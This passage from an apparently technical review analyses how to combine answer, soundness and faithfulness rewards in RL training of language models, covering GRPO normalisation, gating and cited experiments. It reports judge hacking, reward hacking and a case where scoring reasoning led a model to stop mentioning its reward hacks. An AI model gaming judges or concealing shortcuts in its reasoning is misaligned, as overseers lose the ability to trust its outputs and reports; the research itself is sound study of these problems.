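where r₁ is the score of the correct step, r₂ is the score of the wrong one and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the gap between the scores widens, so the model learns to rank the two steps instead of labelling each one.

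The existing labels gave about 26,000 pairs. The researchers increased this to about 220,000 by taking later steps from the same solution and treating them as wrong next steps. For a quadratic equation, this might mean writing down the root before the simplification that leads to it. The step is true but comes too early, which makes it a hard example. It also resembles the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues studied, so this training may be particularly useful against sudden jumps to an answer. The researchers dropped the pairs that the model ranked the wrong way round and introduced harder ones gradually.

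With PRISM, the Qwen model accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but it rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.6%. Training on an enlarged dataset with the usual loss reduced acceptance of wrong steps only to 67.0%, so learning from comparisons was important. If whole solutions had the same error rates as steps, the limit in the example above would rise from 37% to 44%.

Agrawal and colleagues then used both reward models to train Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO. Accuracy on GSM8K was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the original reward model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose slightly, from 14.2% to 15.8%, while accuracy on Minerva and a set of olympiad problems fell by about a point or less. A less lenient reward model can therefore lead to better answers, but these figures don't measure whether fewer of the correct answers had flawed reasoning.

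Problem-specific rubrics are another reply to premise 3, because they specify what a valid solution must contain for the judge to check. Human readers in Mang and colleagues' study found more sound solutions with the rubric reward but no fewer flawed ones, so the reward evidently improved more than the wording.

### When the judge's score rises but accuracy does not

A lenient judge does more damage if the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes during training. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen models on school arithmetic. The only reward was a judge's estimate of whether the final answer was correct, based on the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. The table compares the judge's verdicts with the true answers on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

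| Size of trained model | Judge | Answers accepted, before and after (%) | Correct answers, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 and 100 | 33 and 9 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 57 and 91 | 33 and 25 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47 and 58 | 33 and 33 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78 and 99 | 61 and 43 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69 and 90 | 61 and 59 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66 and 78 | 61 and 61 |

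None of the 12 pairings of model and judge, including those with judges from other families, gained more than four points in average accuracy at any stage. The larger model gained 5.4 points when rewarded for correct answers, so the training method does not alone explain its lack of progress under the judges. The smaller model did not detectably improve even with the correct-answer reward, so its results are weaker evidence about the judges.

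In one solution, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28. The model worked out each number correctly but added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted this fluent solution, although the mistake was easy to see.

Wang also found that accuracy on the training samples rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Checks on four of them showed that the model was mostly becoming more likely to give the answer it already favored, which could be mistaken for better reasoning. When it had to give its single most likely answer, its accuracy had barely changed.

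This test is harsher than the one most designs with auxiliary terms face, because those designs also include an answer reward, which would have rejected 31. But an answer reward can't catch an error that leaves the final answer unchanged, and a judge that overlooks a wrong sum in the last line may also overlook one in the middle of a solution.

Better judges reduce the problem. Within a family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training also generally accepted fewer wrong answers by the end. But size alone isn't a reliable guide, because judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families differed widely. Wang kept every judge fixed during training, whereas Shao and colleagues retrained their proof verifier on the latest model's proofs, which gives it a chance to learn from new kinds of mistake.

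Evaluating a model with a different judge from the one used in training can at least reveal a fall in quality. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training with 1.7-billion-parameter judges on tasks that a program can't check. The trained models eventually earned very high scores from the judges that supplied their rewards. Their scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell steeply when the training judge gave its score without reasoning first. When the training judge reasoned before scoring, the larger judge's scores peaked higher and then fell less. If the researchers had used only the training judges for evaluation, they would have reported steady improvement.

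Other judges performed well. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared judges' verdicts with human ones on 100 answers from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. No judge accepted an answer from either set that people considered wrong. The judges followed the protocol of SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers, so there was little persuasive text to mislead them. The samples are too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent, and the judges assessed answers, not reasoning. Still, the result suggests that premise 3 depends heavily on what the judge has to check.

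### Training that changed what the model mentioned

Google analysed an existing training run to estimate the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three measurements from the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to reward hacking | Fell by 61% |
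| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% fall is in the use of certain words, not in the number of reward hacks that the model openly discussed. Suppose reward hacks rose in line with the features of the solutions, from 100 to 126. The number that the model did not mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, or about 10%. Use of the words can fall much more than that because one response may contain several of them, and may contain them without taking a shortcut.

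In a comparable run where the score no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that scoring the reasoning caused the model to mention its hacking less. It is weaker evidence that scoring the reasoning caused more hacking, since models can also learn to exploit a reward during ordinary training.

The run was small and was not part of any production model. A faithfulness term could have a similar effect when honesty lowers the score. If a model writes that it can't derive the answer and is guessing, a judge of soundness should give it a low score. A guess with a plausible but flawed derivation would score higher if the judge missed the flaw. The reward would then discourage the model from warning readers that its answer is a guess.

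It is hard to tell whether reasoning mentions a shortcut. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two people labelled reasoning from models trained by reinforcement learning, with 15 examples for each task. On two of the tasks, their agreement had a kappa of only 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences in the share of unmentioned shortcuts therefore mean little, though a rise from 11.2% to 36.4% is large.

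### Rewards that depend on more than the text

Scoring evidence against annotations removes the judge that a model might learn to satisfy. *TreeVGR* rewarded boxes that overlapped the annotated ones, and its model gave more correct answers. Better wording can't explain that gain, because the answers were checked against a fixed key. But a model can draw an accurate box without using it to reach the answer, so annotations don't weaken premises 1 and 2.

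Another approach is to reward reasoning for its effect on a model's behavior. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), one model, the planner, writes the reasoning and another, the executor, uses it to carry out the task. The reward is

R = 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × quality × uplift

where execution is the reward for the executor's result, quality is the score for the reasoning, and uplift measures how much the reasoning helps the executor. If the quality score is 0.9 but the reasoning doesn't help, the second term is zero. If the uplift is 0.5, the term adds 0.225. A persuasive explanation therefore earns nothing from this term unless another model can make use of it.

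The quality score still matters. The researchers had trained a reward model on groups of good reasoning and deliberately damaged versions of it. When they replaced that reward model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model following the same rubric, average performance fell from 54.89% to 51.54%. They suggest that the general-purpose model overrated fluent reasoning that missed subtle constraints. The uplift factor can't fully correct this, because flawed reasoning may still help the executor, and so could a plan that merely contains the right answer. Even if reasoning helps an executor, that doesn't show that a model answering questions itself relies on the reasoning it writes.

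## How to combine the terms when one dominates

Extra reward for good reasoning discourages a shortcut only if it outweighs the reward for the additional correct answers the shortcut produces. Suppose a shortcut is right 80% of the time and its reasoning gets an average faithfulness score of 0.3, while honest reasoning on the same questions is right 60% of the time and scores 0.9. The arithmetic is the same whether the score measures soundness, grounding or consistency.

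A correct answer earns 1 and the faithfulness term has weight w. If the trainer adds the two, the average rewards are

shortcut: 0.8 + 0.3w

honest reasoning: 0.6 + 0.9w

Honest reasoning earns more once w exceeds 1/3. Many designs instead pay the faithfulness term only when the answer is correct, which researchers call gating. If each method's score is the same for right and wrong answers, the averages become

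shortcut: 0.8 × (1 + 0.3w) = 0.8 + 0.24w

honest reasoning: 0.6 × (1 + 0.9w) = 0.6 + 0.54w

Now w must exceed 2/3. The threshold doubles because honest reasoning loses its faithfulness reward on 40% of attempts, while the shortcut loses its smaller faithfulness reward on only 20%.

On harder questions, gating can make it impossible to favor honest reasoning. If honest reasoning were right only 25% of the time and the shortcut still 80%, adding the terms would favor honest reasoning for any w above 0.92. With gating, honest reasoning would gain 0.225w and the shortcut 0.24w, so the shortcut would score higher at any weight.

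The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes rewards for reasoning as weighted mixtures in which the answer term "should usually dominate". That advice protects accuracy, but it can also let the shortcut earn more than honest reasoning. With w = 0.2, the answer term clearly dominates, and the shortcut earns 0.86 while honest reasoning earns 0.78.

### Well-argued wrong answers

A large weight creates the opposite danger. Suppose the model's third option is to restate the given facts accurately, avoid the difficult inference and then pick an answer. This cautious style is right 45% of the time and gets a perfect faithfulness score. The table gives the average reward for each behavior.

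| Behavior | Added, w = 0.5 | Added, w = 2 | Gated, w = 0.5 | Gated, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 1.40 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Honest reasoning | 1.05 | 2.40 | 0.87 | 1.68 |
| Cautious restating | 0.95 | 2.45 | 0.68 | 1.35 |

When the trainer adds the terms, honest reasoning earns the most reward only if the weight w is between 1/3 and 1.5. Above 1.5, the model earns more by writing well-supported text, even though it gets more answers wrong. Gating needs a larger weight but makes a large weight safer. With gating, w has no upper limit in this example, because restating facts earns nothing extra when the answer is wrong.

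*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, recommends gating after a plain sum failed to train a search agent properly. The replacement reward was

R = F₁ + F₁ × sigmoid(F₁) × (grounding + cost + redundancy + action penalty)

where F₁ scores the answer from 0 to 1 and the sigmoid is the logistic function. A fully correct answer gets 73% of the total in brackets, a half-correct one gets 31% and a wrong one gets nothing. The gate also removes penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that searches wastefully and fails loses no more than one that fails after a single search.

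*Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) also uses a gated design. Correct responses earn a base reward plus a non-negative bonus for reasoning quality, and wrong ones earn nothing. Apart from penalties for bad formatting, every correct response therefore earns more than every wrong one. Among correct responses, those with better reasoning earn more.

*ADReasoner* (2026), a system that detects Alzheimer's disease from speech, uses a rule between adding the reasoning reward and gating it. The reasoning reward depends on similarity to a reference explanation and on coverage of relevant cues in the speech. If wrong responses in a group get higher reasoning rewards than correct ones, the trainer scales down the reasoning reward. It leaves the reward unchanged in other groups. The trainer also phases in the reasoning rewards, because open-ended explanations are harder to optimise than labels.

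### The shaping theorem and its limits

Reinforcement learning has a classic result about extra rewards that don't change which behavior is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state s a potential Φ(s), which can express how promising that state is. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

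where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the potential, a policy that is optimal with this extra reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Ng and colleagues also prove that any other reward for moving between states may change the optimal policy, unless we know more about the task.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an earlier experiment on a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward is instead based on the change in a potential that rises towards the goal, riding away loses as much reward as riding back gains, so circling earns nothing overall.

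A written solution works the same way. Suppose γ is 1 and the solution passes through states with potentials Φ₀, Φ₁ and so on up to Φ_T. The extra rewards add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the final potential must be zero in tasks that end. The shaping rewards then add up to −Φ₀ for every solution to the question. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. If GRPO uses one total per rollout, subtracting the group's average removes that constant, so the shaping has no effect.

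A faithfulness term, by contrast, is generally meant to change which behavior is best, for example so that honest reasoning that is right 60% of the time beats a shortcut that is right 80% of the time. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover such a term. The small process reward in Xu's analysis was meant to break the tie between a sound solution and an equally accurate shortcut, and potential-based shaping can't do that either. *Length Value Model* (2026) similarly notes that a potential based on expected length changes the intermediate signals but doesn't directly reward a short final output.

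*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) nevertheless claims that a bonus for reasoning quality leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Its potential is the quality score of the partial response, set to zero for the bare question, so the extra rewards add up to the score of the finished response. The 1999 theorem requires the final potential to be zero, but this score varies between responses. Two correct responses with the same answer reward can therefore earn different totals. The bonus may still be useful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

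Some researchers want to keep the answer reward's ordering and use step scores only as guidance. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) studied about 84,000 existing responses to 5,750 questions, in which each line of reasoning had a label of +1 or −1. They added these labels to the answer reward and found the response with the highest total for each question. Of all the responses, 3.2% were wrong but had the highest total, and 44.8% were correct but did not. Adding up the labels rewards long chains of plausible lines, even when they end in a wrong answer.

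One of their corrections subtracts a response's average label from the label of each line. Labels of 1, 1, −1 and 1 become 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and 0.5, which add up to zero. All correct responses then tie for first place, ahead of every wrong one. Forbes and colleagues count all of the 44.8% as damage, but a correct response can also lose first place to a better-reasoned correct response. The correction removes this preference for better reasoning along with the harmful preferences, so a lucky guess again earns as much in total as a careful derivation.

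### What GRPO does to a sum

The thresholds so far concern average rewards over many attempts. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can erase differences that the developer intended. *GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA study by Liu, Dong and colleagues, shows this with two rollouts and two yes-or-no rewards. In the table, one reward is for a correct answer and the other is for soundness. The table gives the second rollout's advantages, and the first rollout's are the same with the opposite sign.

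| First rollout | Second rollout | Rewards added, then normalised | Rewards normalised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and unsound (0) | Lucky guess (1) | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Wrong and unsound (0) | Correct and sound (2) | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| Lucky guess (1) | Correct and sound (2) | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| Any total | The same total | 0 | 0 |

(The values are 0.71 instead of 1 because Liu and colleagues divide by the sample standard deviation, which is larger than the version in the earlier examples.)

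Ordinary GRPO gives a lucky guess and a sound, correct solution the same advantage when each is compared with the same bad rollout. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which makes the sound solution's advantage twice as large as the guess's. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together. The guess still gets a positive advantage, but a smaller one than sound solutions to other questions get.

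Liu and colleagues also give an example with three rollouts, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). Each rollout's total is 1, so ordinary GRPO gives no signal. With equal weights, separate normalisation gives no signal either, although Liu and colleagues write that it would produce non-zero advantages. The first reward becomes (+0.58, +0.58, −1.15) and the second becomes (−0.58, −0.58, +1.15), so they cancel exactly. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, prove that this happens whenever each rollout earns exactly one of the two rewards. Two lucky guesses and one sound solution with a wrong answer would form such a group. Unequal weights would break the tie, but they would also do so under ordinary GRPO.

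Summing the reward terms can also give a correct rollout a negative advantage, as *GDEPO* (2026) shows. That helps when it makes a lucky guess less likely, as in the cups example, but it can also penalize a sound solution that the judge has misread.

### When no rollout is sound

An added term can't discourage guessing if no rollout in the group scores higher on it than the guesses do. For example, suppose that two of eight rollouts for a hard question are guesses that happen to be right, the other six are wrong, and none has sound reasoning. The soundness score is zero for all eight, so adding it doesn't change the differences between their rewards, and their advantages stay the same. The guesses still get +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58.

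When no rollout for a question is both correct and sound, rewarding only rollouts that are both makes every reward zero. Training no longer encourages the guesses, but the model learns nothing from the question. Gating has this effect only when the answer reward also depends on soundness. If correct answers still earn the answer reward without sound reasoning, and soundness only adds a bonus, the guesses keep their full advantage.

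The result changes if one of the six wrong rollouts is sound except for an error at the end that the judge misses. The table compares the two groups, with each reward weighted 1.

| Reward | No sound rollout: guess | No sound rollout: wrong | One sound rollout: guess | One sound rollout: sound but wrong | One sound rollout: other wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
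| Answer plus soundness | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| The same, normalised separately | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.35 | +2.07 | −0.96 |
| Answer plus soundness bonus if correct | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Paid only if correct and sound | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the soundness reward now encourages the nearly correct derivation. Normalising the rewards separately encourages the derivation more than the guesses, because only one rollout in eight earned the soundness reward and a rarer reward has a higher normalised value. Gating the soundness reward penalises the derivation as much as a careless wrong answer.

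*Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a system that answers multiple-choice questions about driving and can call software tools. Its reward scheme gives some credit for valid tool use even when the answer is wrong, because withholding that credit would leave no gradient on questions the model can't yet answer. A correct answer with valid tool use earns more than twice as much as valid tool use alone, so using tools without solving the problem is never the best outcome on a question the model can solve. A developer could treat soundness the same way, with a small reward for sound steps in wrong answers and a much larger one for sound, correct solutions.

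A small weight can still have a large effect under GRPO. If all eight answers are wrong and the judge accepts one rollout's reasoning, that rollout gets a reward of w, the weight, and the other seven get 0. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, so the accepted rollout's advantage is +2.65 whether w is 1 or 0.001. Li and colleagues identify this as a general weakness of static weights. On questions the model never answers correctly, the judge's decision, right or wrong, determines the whole update. Subtracting the average without dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the weight's effect.

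### When one reward is easier to earn

Liu and colleagues tested whether weighting the rewards could make a model put correctness first. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, rather than for faithfulness. The length reward is an extreme case of an easy reward, because a model can meet the limit without understanding the question.

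In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell at first. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried smaller weights on length. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share.

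Paying the length reward only for correct answers had a much larger effect. The table gives the results on AIME.

| Length reward | Training method | Correct (%) | Over the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| Only for correct answers | GRPO | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| Only for correct answers | GDPO | 57.7 | 12.3 |

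With gating, the model gave up fewer correct answers to stay short, but accuracy did not improve on every benchmark. Under GRPO, gating lowered accuracy by about a point on three of the other four benchmarks and left the fourth unchanged. Under GDPO, it raised accuracy on two of the four. More reliably, gating let developers use the weight to set a priority, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily changed how often the model exceeded the length limit.

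Rewarding short responses can even make a model start guessing. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to generate queries, with a penalty for long reasoning added to the quality reward. The share of responses with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and query quality ended at 64.8%, compared with 73.2% when training rewarded only quality. Li and colleagues observed a more extreme version of this in mathematics, when they gave Qwen3-4B an extra reward for responses under 200 tokens. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was right on new problems.

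| Reward | At least one of four correct (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6 | 497 |
| Correctness | 63.4 | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3 | 9 |
| The two normalised separately, then added | 21.7 | 9 |
| Paid only if correct and brief | 21.9 | 9 |
| Correctness, with more if also brief | 58.1 | 175 |

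In the nine-token responses, the model gave a bare answer without solving the problem. Only the last design avoided this. It gives 0.5 for a correct answer, 1 for a correct and brief one, and 0 for a wrong one. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and brief failed because long correct solutions got nothing, so short guesses were an easy way to get some reward. A developer who rewarded only correct and sound answers could have the same problem if the judge accepted guesses with neat justifications more often than difficult derivations.

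Li and colleagues explain these failures with a simple model of training in which one behavior always earns the easier reward and the other earns the answer reward with probability ρ. If no response can earn both rewards, the highest safe ratio of the easier reward's weight to the answer reward's weight depends on ρ and on which behavior the language model starts with.

| Chance of a correct answer (ρ) | Highest safe weight, starting mostly with answer-seeking | Highest safe weight, starting mostly with the easier reward |
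|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

An entry of 1 means that any smaller weight was safe, and 0 means that even 0.001 was too large. A training set contains questions of varying difficulty, so one weight can't suit them all. The effect of a weight also varied between real models. With a deliberately faulty reward for negative answers, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 left Qwen3-4B's score at 61.6%, but Qwen3-1.7B's score fell to 4.0%. Lower weights on the faulty reward delayed the smaller model's collapse but didn't prevent it.

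Unlike brevity, sound reasoning usually makes a correct answer more likely. Li and colleagues prove that adding equal rewards can fail even when some responses earn both, but only if the model can earn the easier reward without solving the problem. Whether that applies to soundness depends on the judge. If the judge is lenient, soundness is the easier reward, and the model may write reasoning that passes the judge but leads to a wrong answer. With a strict judge and a two-option question, the correct answer is easier to earn, so the model may guess. One team that summed correctness and faithfulness rewards also found that they conflicted, so the problem isn't confined to length.

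Li and colleagues choose which reward controls the gate by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes its output distribution least. This method selected correctness in every test, but the other rewards were brevity, program speed and deliberate flaws. The researchers also acknowledge that a small change doesn't prove that a reward measures what the developer wants. For example, a lenient soundness judge might barely change the model's behavior while accepting its existing errors.

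### When one reward varies more

A reward's influence also depends on how much it varies within a group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, show that rewards with high variance dominate GRPO's advantages. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the total. Suppose half the answers are right, so the answer reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and a judge's soundness scores are bunched around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With equal weights, the advantage has a correlation of 0.995 with the answer reward and only 0.10 with soundness. The developer has weighted the terms equally, but soundness hardly affects training.

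Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with rewards for accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, the readability reward dominated even though it was the less important one. Readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability.

MO-GRPO normalises the rewards separately, as GDPO later did, so that uncorrelated rewards have equal influence. In the same experiment, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. GPT-4o-mini chose the MO-GRPO model's translations over the original model's 68.8% of the time, and the GRPO model's over the original's 35.6% of the time. But one reward can still be easier to earn than another, which is why Li and colleagues still saw short guesses after separate normalisation.

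Separate normalisation also magnifies small differences. If a judge gives four rollouts nearly identical scores, the differences may be noise, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation makes them as large as a real difference in correctness. He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, give an example in which fluctuations of 0.05 become advantages of ±1.41 and reverse the order of two rollouts. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, calculates each reward's coefficient of variation (CV), its standard deviation divided by its average, over the whole batch. The weight is that reward's share of the total:

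weight of reward k = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

Suppose the soundness scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.125. When 10% of answers are correct, the answer reward has a CV of 3 and gets 96% of the weight. When 90% are correct, its CV is 0.33 and it gets 73%. Soundness therefore gains weight as the model answers more questions correctly. But if the trainer applies the weights before ordinary GRPO normalisation, soundness still has little influence at 90%. Its correlation with the advantage is only about 0.12 if the two rewards are uncorrelated.

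He and colleagues tested SAW on software tool use, with rewards for correct calls and correct formatting. Correctness levelled off after about 25 to 30 steps, and formatting improved later. The gains from SAW were small, as the table shows.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.55 | 33.53 | 33.82 | 34.02 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.27 | 36.35 | 35.58 | 36.62 |

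These rewards came from fixed rules. If a judge scored the reasoning instead, a high CV could mean that the reasoning varies in quality or that the judge is inconsistent, and SAW would increase the weight in either case. Kancheti and colleagues adapt weights for a different reason, treating consistency and grounding as constraints that the model should satisfy.

### Process and outcome weights in a small model

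The most direct comparison of weights on answers and reasoning is by Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems with

R = λ × process + (1 − λ) × outcome

The outcome reward is 1 for the right answer. The process reward is the share of the model's steps that match calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for writing more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. The process reward is stricter than soundness in one respect, because a valid alternative method may not match the reference. It can also be more lenient, because the calculations can match even when the reasoning between them is invalid.

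The table gives accuracy on 1,319 test questions. GPT-4o was used only to classify errors. Trace validity was measured separately, on a sample of 45 questions, as the share of solutions with no contradictions, invalid transformations or unsupported jumps.

| Process weight (λ) | Outcome weight | Correct answers (%) | Valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 33.1 | 56 |
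| 0 | 1 | 53.8 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4 | – |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1 | 60 |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7 | 22 |

A small weight on the process reward did worse than no weight, but larger weights improved accuracy. The model trained only on process rewards gave the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning. Its steps were less valid than the outcome-trained model's on both relevant measures in the detailed results, although the paper's abstract reports the opposite. They also matched the reference less often (64% compared with 77%). The model wrote long solutions that repeated steps or contradicted themselves.

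The mixture with 90% of the weight on process had the most valid reasoning and nearly the highest accuracy, although the usual advice is to let the answer reward dominate. The process reward here compares calculations with a reference solution, and the last of those calculations normally gives the answer, so it also rewards correctness indirectly. A judge without a reference solution would not protect correctness in this way.

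The model trained with process rewards alone gave 10 valid solutions out of 45, compared with 18 for outcome rewards alone and 27 for the 90% mixture. These differences are large but involve few questions. Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much of the pattern, including the dip at a process weight of 0.1, would recur. Their CoT-Pass@1 measure matches the share of correct answers and, unlike Wen and colleagues' CoT-Pass@K, doesn't exclude correct answers with invalid reasoning.

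## One reward with all three terms: spatial questions about images

In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti and colleagues train a model on spatial questions about images, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. They reward correct answers, localisation and faithfulness together, and compare several ways of combining the three terms. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 65.1% over 1,000 steps, but the share of responses whose reasoning contradicted the answer rose from 7.4% to 26.1%. In one response, the model wrote that a photograph showed two giraffes, then correctly answered three. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found a similar decline in consistency when they trained the same base model on other spatial questions.

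### What each term measures

| Score | What it measures | When it counts | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Whether the answer matches the known one | Always | None |
| Consistency | Whether a judge says the answer follows from the reasoning | Correct answers | 0.95 |
| Grounding | Share of visual claims that a judge marks as true | Correct answers | 0.95 |
| Box overlap | How well the model's boxes match annotated ones | Questions with annotated boxes | 0.7 |

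The consistency judge answers yes or no and is instructed to ignore whether the reasoning is factually right. The grounding judge, the only one that is given the image, rates each sentence separately and skips those that make no visual claim. A response with one sentence of planning, three true claims and one false one gets a grounding score of 3/4. Box overlap is measured with a variant of IoU that also accounts for the distance between the boxes' centres and the difference in their proportions. Only about 20,000 of the 49,000 training questions had annotated boxes.

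Consistency and grounding count only when the answer is correct, so that a model can't earn them with an accurate, coherent description that ends in the wrong answer. But a model can still present a guess as an observation. Suppose the question is whether a lamp or a pillow is closer to the camera, and the model guesses, writing "the pillow is closer". If the guess is right, that sentence is also a true visual claim that leads to the answer, so the response earns full marks for answer, consistency and grounding. A careful response with five visual claims, one of them false, gets a grounding score of only 0.8. On a question like this, only the box term requires more than a correct guess.

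### Weights that rise when a score is too low

Kancheti and colleagues treat the three extra scores as constraints. The aim is to maximise accuracy while keeping each score's average above its minimum. The standard way to handle such a problem is to give each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and to adjust the weights as training proceeds:

1. The trainer averages each score over the responses in the batch to which it applies. If there are fewer than eight of these, it leaves the weight alone.
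2. It raises the weight if the average is below the minimum and lowers it if the average is above.
3. It normalises each score separately within the group of five rollouts, multiplies the result by the score's weight and adds it to the answer's advantage.

The rule for the weight is

new weight = old weight + 0.05 × (minimum − average score)

Every weight starts at 1 and can't exceed 5. If the average consistency score is 0.80, the consistency weight rises to 1 + 0.05 × (0.95 − 0.80) = 1.0075. If the average is 0.99, the weight falls to 0.998.

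The weights change slowly, and because the minimums are so high, they rise more easily than they fall. An average score can't exceed 1, so the consistency weight can fall by at most 0.0025 per step and would need at least 400 steps to go from 1 to 0. If grounding stayed at 0.73, its weight would rise by 0.011 per step and reach the limit of 5 after about 364 steps. A score already close to its minimum keeps roughly its original weight.

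A larger weight also can't create a training signal when all the rollouts get the same score. Suppose all five rollouts answer correctly and one of them contradicts its answer. The consistency scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which normalise to +0.5 for each consistent rollout and −2 for the other. If all five contradict their answers, every normalised consistency score is zero, even with the separate normalisation that Liu and colleagues use, so raising the weight from 1 to 5 has no effect.

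In the group with one contradiction, adding the scores before normalising gives the same advantages as normalising them separately, +0.5 and −2, if the responses' other scores are equal. The two methods differ only when more than one kind of score varies within the group.

### Comparing ways to combine the terms

Kancheti and colleagues trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. They first fine-tuned each on worked examples that a 72-billion-parameter model had produced through a tree search, including some that contain a mistake and its correction. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B supplied the consistency and grounding scores during reinforcement learning, and GPT-5.4 judged the finished models. The tests covered seven benchmarks with about 6,300 questions.

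For comparison, the researchers also combined the terms into a single reward under ordinary GRPO, in two ways:

added: ⅓ answer + ⅓ (answer × consistency) + ⅓ (format × box overlap)

multiplied: ½ (answer × consistency) + ½ (format × box overlap)

The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Correct answers (%) | Contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 65.2 | 26.1 |
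| Terms added | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Terms multiplied | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Separate normalisation, consistency only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
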